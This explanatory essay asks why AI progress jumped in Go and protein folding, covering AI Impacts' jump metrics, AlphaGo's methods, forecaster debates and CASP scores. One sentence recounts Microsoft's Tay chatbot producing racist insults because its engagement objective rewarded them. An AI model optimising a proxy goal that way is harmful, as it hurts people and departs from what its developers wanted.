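# Why AI jumped suddenly in Go and protein folding, and whether general ability could jump the same way

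## What counts as a sudden jump, and the four properties said to cause it

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory by placing stones on a grid. Protein folding, as a computing problem, means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In both, artificial intelligence (AI) systems from DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, moved years ahead of the earlier trend, in Go between 2015 and 2017 and in protein folding in 2020. Researchers disagree about whether general ability, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, could jump the same way.

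While AI improves along its past trend, governments and companies can use that trend to prepare for what comes next. A jump would give them less warning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make very sudden events, a single decisive moment of deployment, and one party gaining a commanding lead more likely. The group was not convinced that such a jump is likely, but it called the question open.

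Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance abruptly, listed DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 when a critic asked for historical examples of the pattern. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, gave a reason to discount Go in a written discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra: there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". His remark is part of a common reply, which is that Go and protein folding share four properties that general ability lacks: a precise objective, easy simulation or checking, a fixed public benchmark, and a small field with modest prior investment.

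### How to measure a jump

People close to a field tend to describe a jump by their surprise at it. The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's first win over a professional player a "large, sudden jump in strength", as Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reported in 2016. Surprise depends on what people had been watching, though, and it gives no way to compare Go with proteins. AI Impacts therefore counts in years. It takes the size of an advance, works out how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce it, and subtracts the time that really passed:

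years ahead of trend = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years that passed

Suppose a program's rating rises by 50 points a year and then gains 600 points in one year. It has made 12 years of progress in one, which puts it 11 years ahead of trend. If a measure stalls for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress all at once, it is zero years ahead of trend, so AI Impacts does not count it as a jump.

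Many technologies improve by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount, and for these the same calculation uses doublings. If a measure used to double every ten years and then grows eightfold in one year, it has doubled three times. That is 30 years of progress at the old rate, so the measure is 29 years ahead of its earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020) sorts jumps, which it calls "discontinuities", by size. A moderate jump is 10 to 100 years of progress at the past rate, made all at once, and a large one is at least 100 years. A jump of either size is robust if it clearly breaks from a clear trend. Robustness is a matter of researchers' judgement, and the criterion accounts for noisy data, since a new point off the line is unsurprising when the earlier points don't fit a line well.

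The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the power of explosives. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, in 20 of the trends. Only ten events, such as the first pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb, passed the stricter test of producing a jump that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump, and the average trend had one per thousand years. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends they expected to contain jumps. Two of the areas, computer chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. Go and protein folding were not in the set.

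Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. None occurred in the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. Six is a small number, but a broad measure of AI ability seems more like the second group. Fifteen trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend rather than a one-off.

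### Why the answer depends on the metric and the trend

Games have an unusually good yardstick in the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts the share of points each will win, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share E is:

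E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For equal players, D is zero and E is one half. For a rating lead of 200, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and E is 1 divided by 1.316, or about 76% of the points.

The formula also shows how much the choice of metric can matter. In the invented example, a normal year's gain of 50 Elo points lets the new program take about 57% of the game points against last year's version, while the gain of 600 gives it about 97%. If the program gained another 600 Elo points the year after, that would be a second jump of the same size on the Elo scale. But its share of game points against the original program would rise only from 97% to 99.9%, and someone who tracked only that share might conclude that progress had stopped.

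Elo ratings that come from a program playing closely related programs tend to exaggerate differences at the top, as Christiano noted in the discussion with Yudkowsky. Elo ratings also combine the effects of better methods and bigger computers, which is why AI Impacts wanted Go measured by Elo "adjusted for hardware", in a research proposal quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Christiano's estimate of the jump in Go rose from about five years to about ten when he recalculated it in Elo points instead of handicap stones, which moves Go from below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum to about at it. That minimum suits ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries, but in AI a five-year lead can matter a great deal. It therefore makes sense to report the number of years and worry less about whether the jump counts as sudden.

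The history of technology has starker cases. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts estimates that the cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so on that metric there was no advance. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, yet the group found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of destruction, though it considered its evidence on cost weak.

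The choice of trend can affect the size of a jump just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Against an exponential trend drawn from Royal Navy warships, it was around 400 years ahead. But a hyperbola, which climbs towards the vertical as it approaches a fixed date, fits the warships rather better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives rules of thumb for choosing a trend. The researchers assume linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly require something else. After one burst of progress they keep the old, slower rate, and they adopt the faster one only after two bursts in a row.

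Some jumps come from a threshold that hides steady progress until someone crosses it. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years by then, but none had the range to cross, so their progress didn't appear in the record. People could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by following the record alone. How much warning people get therefore depends partly on which trends they follow, a lesson Grace also drew from the first intercontinental missiles.

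### How AI systems learn

Three terms from machine learning make the four properties easier to follow. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, called artificial neurons, that pass signals from one layer to the next. The network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the ones after it. With suitable weights, a network can translate an English sentence into Turkish or estimate who will win from a board position.

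Training is the search for suitable weights. The network produces an output, a formula scores it, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Over a very large number of examples, these small adjustments add up to a skill that nobody programmed.

Reinforcement learning does not require worked examples. The system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts to earn more reward. In games, it can learn through self-play, practising against copies of itself so that it always meets an opponent of its own strength. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces self-play to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. Neural networks made self-play more powerful because they can draw general lessons from the endless data it supplies.

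### The four properties

A precise objective is a goal that a computer can score without human judgement. Chess has about the simplest objective possible, with plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. There is no such score for a letter of condolence. A driverless car has to get its passenger there promptly, obey the law and weigh risks to human life, and somebody must decide how much each of these counts. An objective can also be precise but reward the wrong behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. Engagement is easy to count, but racist insults produced a lot of it, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day. General ability would need a score that keeps matching what people want as a system gets better at raising it.

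Cheap simulation or checking lets an AI practise with little time or money. A simulator is a program that reproduces a domain's rules well enough for an AI to practise in it. Checking means finding out whether an attempt succeeded. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Breeding an apple tree that survives hard frosts has a fairly precise objective, but the grower may wait years for each result. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), breaks the property into three conditions. A system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and get a reward for the good ones. These conditions can be hard to meet in robotics. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that simulators supplied the basic physics but missed the details of touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap took practice in the real world.

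A fixed public benchmark is a standard test that is open to everyone and always scored by the same rules. Marathon running has one, because the distance never changes and the times are public, but home cooking does not. A benchmark gives competitors a common target, which may speed up their progress. It also produces the record needed to calculate a trend, which makes it harder to judge whether benchmarks cause jumps. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and had to leave many out for lack of data. If home cooking had suddenly made a century's worth of progress in 1950, no data would show it. Some of the link between benchmarks and jumps must exist because people can only detect jumps where someone kept records.

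The last property is a small field with modest prior investment of people, money and computing. In a village soapbox race, for example, one entrant with an engineering degree and a wind tunnel could beat the course record by a wide margin in a season. The fuel economy of family cars is not a small field, since large companies have worked on it for decades and made the easy gains long ago. AI Impacts argues that if an advance promises outsized rewards, people will spend more and more to reach it, until the cost offsets much of the reward. Measures that many people care about should therefore tend to rise smoothly, and jumps should occur in neglected ones. The Paris Gun of the First World War fits this well. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, against an earlier record of about one mile, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time. The German army wanted it for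 its effect on morale, but it was a poor weapon, and earlier armies had seen no point in building one.

The atomic bomb fits less well, because it came from a large field. By Christiano's figures, the United States accounted for roughly 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time. He treats the bomb as the outer limit of what is plausible, and notes that the project took only a couple of per cent of American munitions spending. The bomb was still a large and robust jump on a metric that armies cared about, and it shows that heavy investment lowers the odds of a jump but doesn't rule one out. AI Impacts also applied the test of prior effort to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with one method. A jump there would raise the group's expectation of other jumps only if people had already been trying to do well on the metric that jumped.

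### Hassabis's three criteria

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), list three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible combinations to search, a clear metric to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator (or both).

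Hassabis's clear metric is the same as the precise objective. His simulator corresponds to simulation that takes little compute, but he accepts data in its place. That substitution was essential for proteins, because working out a single structure in the laboratory can take years. DeepMind had a public archive of about 170,000 structures that experimenters had already solved. None of the four properties corresponds to his huge search space. The size of that space explains why older methods struggled, since nobody can try all of the roughly 10^170 positions in Go.

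Hassabis's list includes neither the size of the field nor a public benchmark. He did describe CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994, as the field's gold-standard test, but he didn't make such a test a condition for success. The omissions make sense because he was describing where AI works, while the four properties are supposed to explain where it improves suddenly. Progress on a problem that meets all three of his criteria could still be steady if enough people had been working on it for long enough.

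Hassabis also draws a broader conclusion than people who cite the four properties to play down the two jumps. He calls learning a model of a domain and then using it to guide a search "a very general solution" that fits many problems. If he is right, precise objectives and easy practice are not rare, and the case against further jumps has to rest mainly on how much work people have already put in.

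## Go: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2015–2017

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Almost four decades later, a decent club player could still beat every program.

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. In an uneven game, the weaker player gets a handicap of extra stones placed before play begins. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, so people in computer Go often measured progress in stones.

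In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, received 11-stone handicaps against three Taiwanese trainee professionals and beat two of them. That result puts it at about 6 kyu by the method used in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a *New York Times* article from the same year: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go."

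Chess programs win by reading ahead. They try each legal move and each reply, stop after some number of moves, and score the position with a formula. This is harder in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, against 80. Programmers also failed to find a good formula for judging who is ahead, because every stone is alike and its worth depends on the stones around it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

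### Monte Carlo tree search

By 2003 some programmers were judging positions by random playouts instead of a formula. The program plays random moves for both sides from the current position until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this thousands of times. A move that leads to more wins is probably better. Go suits the method well, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), because a move only adds a stone to an empty point, so random play soon fills the board and produces a result. The playouts are independent, so a program can run many at once on separate processors.

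Playouts alone produced only weak amateur play. In 2006 programmers combined them with a search through the tree of possible moves and replies. The combined method is called Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the win rate and number of visits for every move and reply it has explored, and it favors lines with high win rates or few visits when choosing what to try next. Promising lines get most of the playouts, which makes the program's estimates for them more accurate.

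The new search quickly made programs stronger. GNU Go, an older kind of program, won the full-board event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and MoGo, which used the new search, won it in 2007, according to a list of results from the University of Alberta. GNU Go played at around 10 kyu, and Monte Carlo programs reached 2 or 3 dan within a few years, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). According to the history in *Computer Go*, the program Zen was at 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server, in 2011. A Go forum thread from March 2012 is titled *Computers reach 6d on KGS*. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap in 2013.

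After that, progress slowed. According to *Learning to Play*, programs got little further than 4 or 5 dan "despite much effort by researchers", and in 2015 the best KGS rank of both Crazy Stone and Zen was still 6 dan. Christiano put the longer-run pace at about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, a figure he took from Grace (2013). *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's report, found mostly smooth, incremental progress in the areas it covered.

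The teams working on Go before AlphaGo were small. A few amateurs wrote the early programs, and from about 1990 a growing number of programmers worked on Go full time. In late 2014 some of them began trying deep neural networks, which have many layers. No earlier system had run at close to AlphaGo's scale, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019).

### How AlphaGo worked

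A tree search has to choose which moves to explore and estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. Random playouts do both crudely. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a neural network for each task.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Small improvements in accuracy made the network a much stronger player.

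DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play. The copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Drawing opponents at random from a pool of old versions kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without reading any moves ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 playouts for every move.

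The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so when DeepMind trained the network on whole human games, it memorised the outcomes. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The error was then about 0.23 on both the training positions and new ones. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing many games to the end with the policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

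AlphaGo's search puts these parts together:

1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest sum Q + u, and repeats this at each position it reaches. Q is the move's average result so far. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Moves that strong players favour therefore get early attention, and the bonus shrinks as the visits add up.
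2. When the program reaches a position it has not yet explored, it scores it twice. The value network gives an estimate v, and a fast playout to the end of the game gives a result z of plus or minus one. The position's score is (1 − λ)v + λz. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so an estimate of 0.2 and a won playout give a score of 0.6.
3. The program uses that score to update Q and N for every move on the path.
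4. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most often.

Each part of AlphaGo added to its strength. Running on one machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Removing the value network alone lowered its rating to 2,416, removing only playouts lowered it to 2,177, and removing only the policy network lowered it to 2,077. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in the test, was rated 1,929. The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone had four handicap stones.

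In October 2015 a version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with shorter thinking time. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. This version had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

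### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, the next published system, which needed much less human help. DeepMind stopped training on human games, so the program began from random play. It also replaced the handmade descriptions of the board, such as how many stones a move would capture, with just the positions of the stones. A single network replaced the policy and value networks, and the search no longer used playouts.

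The main new idea was to put the search inside the training. At each position of a self-play game, the program searches 1,600 lines before it moves. The share of visits that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, p. After the game, the training software adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this error:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term falls as the network's estimate v gets closer to the actual result z. The second falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's. The third discourages large weights, so that the network doesn't just memorise games. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to learn from.

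In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on four TPUs while its opponent used 48. A second, larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

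DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. The human games had evidently been a shortcut that AlphaGo did not need.

In the paper's other comparisons, part of the gain came from network design. When Silver and colleagues replaced the older kind of network with a residual network, the rating rose by more than 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Researchers had developed residual networks for recognising images, so some of the progress in Go came from a much larger neighbouring field.

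### Christiano's estimate of the jump

In 2021 Christiano estimated how far ahead of trend DeepMind's Go programs were. By his count, programs had reached 4–5 dan in 2012, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4–5 stones stronger, which is close to one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero added about eight more stones. After subtracting about three stones for extra computing power, he put the lead at about six years, then lowered it to five because ratings from self-play tend to run high. He called the final system AlphaZero, which is DeepMind's later program for several games, but the graph he cited is from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

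Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones because this would hide progress at the top if a stone is worth more among professionals than among amateurs. He suspected that somebody had picked a measure in hindsight that made the jump look predictable, and said that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional was "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". Christiano answered that he meant a fixed 230 Elo points by a stone, and that the graph behind his trend predated AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the clarification.

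Christiano then redid the sum in Elo. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs and the earlier rate at about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. He took off at least two years for hardware and something for self-play, which gave seven to nine, but his best guess after weighing everything was about ten. The same method gives a lead for each version of AlphaGo:

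| Program | Date | Chips in play | Elo rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | (baseline) |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 3 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 11 |

The ratings come from Silver and colleagues. The last column uses Christiano's rate and his starting year of 2012, without subtracting anything for hardware. More than half of the lead came after the match with Lee Sedol, which surprised the public.

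Christiano's starting point is debatable because DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If we count from 2015, the same gain puts AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead. His choice is still reasonable, because the top KGS rank was already 6 dan in 2012. Programs therefore seem to have stalled, and a program that makes up for a stall is only catching up with the earlier trend.

The lead also depends on the assumed rate of earlier progress. At one stone a year, or 230 points, it falls from 11 years to about nine. DeepMind's ratings roughly suggest a slower rate. GNU Go, the champion of 2006, had 431 points in a later version, and Crazy Stone had 1,929 in 2015. That is about 170 points a year, which would make the jump larger than Christiano's figure.

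Other doubts suggest a lower estimate. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those matches calibrate the scale against humans only up to Lee Sedol's level. Above that, the ratings are based on games between DeepMind's own programs. These ratings are at least consistent with one another. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master implies that Zero would win 87% of their games, and it won 89%.

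Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had reached 5 dan by 2012, because the tests might have used narrow conditions. His doubt had some basis, since Zen earned its 5-dan rank in games at 15 seconds a move, which favours a computer. If the early programs were weaker than their ranks, DeepMind's gain over them was larger. With errors possible in both directions, a lead of seven to fourteen years seems a fair range, and Christiano's estimate of ten is near the middle.

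### Evidence that the jump was smaller

Brundage wrote before the Lee Sedol match that much of AlphaGo's lead came from its computing power. In DeepMind's tests, the same program had a rating of 2,181 with one GPU, 2,890 with eight, and 3,168 with 280. The one-GPU version was about 250 points, or roughly one stone, above Crazy Stone. The comparison is rough, because AlphaGo had two seconds a move in these tests and Crazy Stone was tested with five. Brundage concluded that the programs represented different states of the art, one for a small team with little hardware and one for a large team with a lot.

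He also pointed out that DeepMind's comparison left out the newest rival programs, two of which used neural networks. One, by researchers at Facebook, had climbed two or three dan in a few months to a solid 5 dan. The other, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and that people should have expected a gain like this once a company put new money, data and hardware into the problem.

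Hardware explains the 2015 jump better than the 2017 one. Going from one GPU to eight added about 700 Elo points, but going from eight to 280 added fewer than 300, so more chips alone would not have taken the 2015 program to 5,185. AlphaGo Zero reached that rating on a single machine, though training it took a great deal of computing, which Christiano's deduction for hardware used during play does not cover. Brundage had left open whether AlphaGo depended on the human games from KGS, and he wrote that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive, which AlphaGo Zero did 19 months later.

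In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Handicap games support his forecast. In 2012 programs could beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap. If the handicap they needed had shrunk by one stone a year, they would have played professionals evenly in 2016, the year Lee Sedol lost.

The gap was wider on the Elo scale. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500, about 1,570 points above Crazy Stone. A program gaining 200 points a year from 2012 would have reached his level in about 2020. AlphaGo therefore beat the human champion about four years early by Elo, but on time by handicap stones. The two dates differ because, as Yudkowsky suspected, a handicap stone is worth more Elo at the top of the game than among amateurs. Neither calculation includes the 1,400 points that DeepMind added in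 the next year and a half.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), from AI Impacts, found that programs beat human beginners by 1987 at the latest and passed the best humans in about 2017, so the crossing took more than 30 years. Grace warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in rated tournaments. Her finding is evidence against AI moving from beginner to superhuman overnight. It is weaker evidence about how sudden the last step was, because a jump can follow 25 years of slow progress.

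### How surprised were forecasters?

Most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a program to reach champion level soon, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave about the same figure in his book *Superintelligence* that year, by extending the trend of programs improving by one dan a year.

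Others were less pessimistic. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on a poker program that played almost perfectly, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Experts at a game AI gathering around the same time generally agreed, correctly, that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's result against Fan Hui in January 2016, before the match against Lee Sedol. On 8 March, the day before the first game against Lee, forecasts on Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chance of winning the match at 65%, and those on Metaculus put it at 64%, so its win should not have been very surprising to forecasters on either site.

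Yudkowsky, however, recalled that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of winning. He used the match as evidence that they had failed to see a jump coming. When a reader quoted the sites' figures, he replied that they covered all users and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. The overall figures can't show whether he was right about that group. Forecasts on an earlier Metaculus question about 2016 do seem to have risen sharply after the January announcement, so there was a surprise, but it came two months before the match. Even that rise is weak evidence of a jump, because someone could have expected a win within five years and still thought 2016 unlikely.

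### Which of the four properties held

Go had a precise objective because every game ends in a win or a loss, and DeepMind used only that result as the reward. Human players stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and their scoring methods give no clear result if a game ends earlier. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

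Go was also easy to simulate. A program that knows the rules has a perfect simulator, and AlphaGo could run about 1,000 fast playouts a second on one processor thread. DeepMind could therefore generate 30 million games to train the value network, compared with the 160,000 in its archive of human games. But Go programmers already had a clear result and a perfect simulator in 1968, and progress was slow for decades afterward. These two features may have been necessary for the jump, but they can't explain why it came in 2015.

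Go had a fixed public benchmark only in a loose sense. The Computer Olympiad had run since 1989, but it ranked programs against each other, and the field changed from year to year. KGS gave every program a public rank based on games against whoever was online. Matches against professionals came closest to a fixed standard, because the best humans improve slowly, but even there conditions varied widely. One event in 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. These records were good enough to draw only a rough trend, which is why much of the size of the jump is disputed. DeepMind calculated its own Elo figures from a private tournament, anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908.

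The last property, a small field with modest prior investment, held only until about 2014. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, more than any earlier Go program had, and trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about a month. Christiano's phrase "extremely little investment" is accurate for the years before, but it can mislead as an explanation of the jump. Low spending had left easy gains, but finding them quickly took a company with money, hardware and experts. Without such a company, Go programs might have kept gaining about a stone a year.

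Money, too, explains only part of the jump. Only one or two people worked on Facebook's program, yet neural networks improved it by two or three dan in a few months. Its developers could move this fast because researchers in a much larger field had already worked out how to train such networks.

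## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

After Go, DeepMind's best-known project was predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that had occupied far more researchers and came with no simulator to practise in. Proteins do much of the work in living cells, from carrying oxygen to fighting infection. Each is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape takes months to years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 different proteins had a known shape, against billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to compute the shape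 from the sequence.

### A blind contest and its score

Researchers test their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, or are about to work out, and send the sequences to research groups. The groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. According to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*, the predictors don't know the structures and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000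 predictions at CASP14 in 2020.

Some target proteins resemble one with a known structure, which a predictor can use as a template. Others have no detectable relative with a known structure. CASP calls these free-modelling targets, and for most of the contest's history the scores on them were far lower. Most CASP targets are harder to predict than a structure picked at random from those that laboratories have recently solved, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

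The main score is GDT, short for global distance test. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position. They measure in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, the score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

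P1 is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 Å of their true position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction places 45 of them within 1 Å, 70 within 2 Å, 88 within 4 Å and 97 within 8 Å. The score is the average of these four percentages, which is 75. A prediction that placed every amino acid within 2 Å would still need 60 of them within 1 Å to score 90.

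Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 contest, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score around 20. A score of about 50 means the overall fold is roughly right, and about 70 means it is accurate. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also correct. Laboratory structures contain errors too, so even a perfect method would be very unlikely to score 100, and the organisers treat anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

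### Best scores on hard targets

For about ten years before the 2012 contest, the best scores on free-modelling targets hardly moved, according to AlQuraishi's earlier essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). Progress resumed when researchers began using evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so a program can compare the same protein across many species, find pairs that change together, and infer that they are close in space. The method did little for hard targets in 2014, because most had too few related sequences, but it worked well in 2016. Around the same time, Jinbo Xu's group began using deep neural networks to find the touching pairs more accurately.

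DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018, at CASP13. Its program, now usually called AlphaFold 1, used a neural network to estimate the probability of different distances between each pair of amino acids. A simple optimisation procedure then adjusted the chain to fit those estimates as closely as possible. AlphaFold 1 ranked first. AlQuraishi calculated that its gain on hard targets was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, while the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the average.

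AlQuraishi graphed these scores. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a post by a blogger who read his essay (automatic-ally, 2018), puts the best score at 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018. That 18-point gain was 1.8 times the usual pace, which implies a usual gain of 10 points per contest and puts the best score in 2012 at about 20. AlQuraishi also wrote that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold 1's, so the 2014 score must have been about 22. The 2020 figure is the value for the hardest targets on the trend line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew through the best predictions.

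| Contest | Year | Best score on hard targets | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP10 | 2012 | about 20 | end of a flat decade |
| CASP11 | 2014 | about 22 | first evidence from evolution |
| CASP12 | 2016 | about 40 | more sequences, first deep networks |
| CASP13 | 2018 | about 58 | AlphaFold 1 |
| CASP14 | 2020 | about 85 | AlphaFold 2 |

These numbers are rough. Target difficulty varies between contests, and the 2012 figure is probably too low, since it is no better than a random prediction would score. If the true figure was higher, progress before 2016 was slower and the later jump was larger by comparison.

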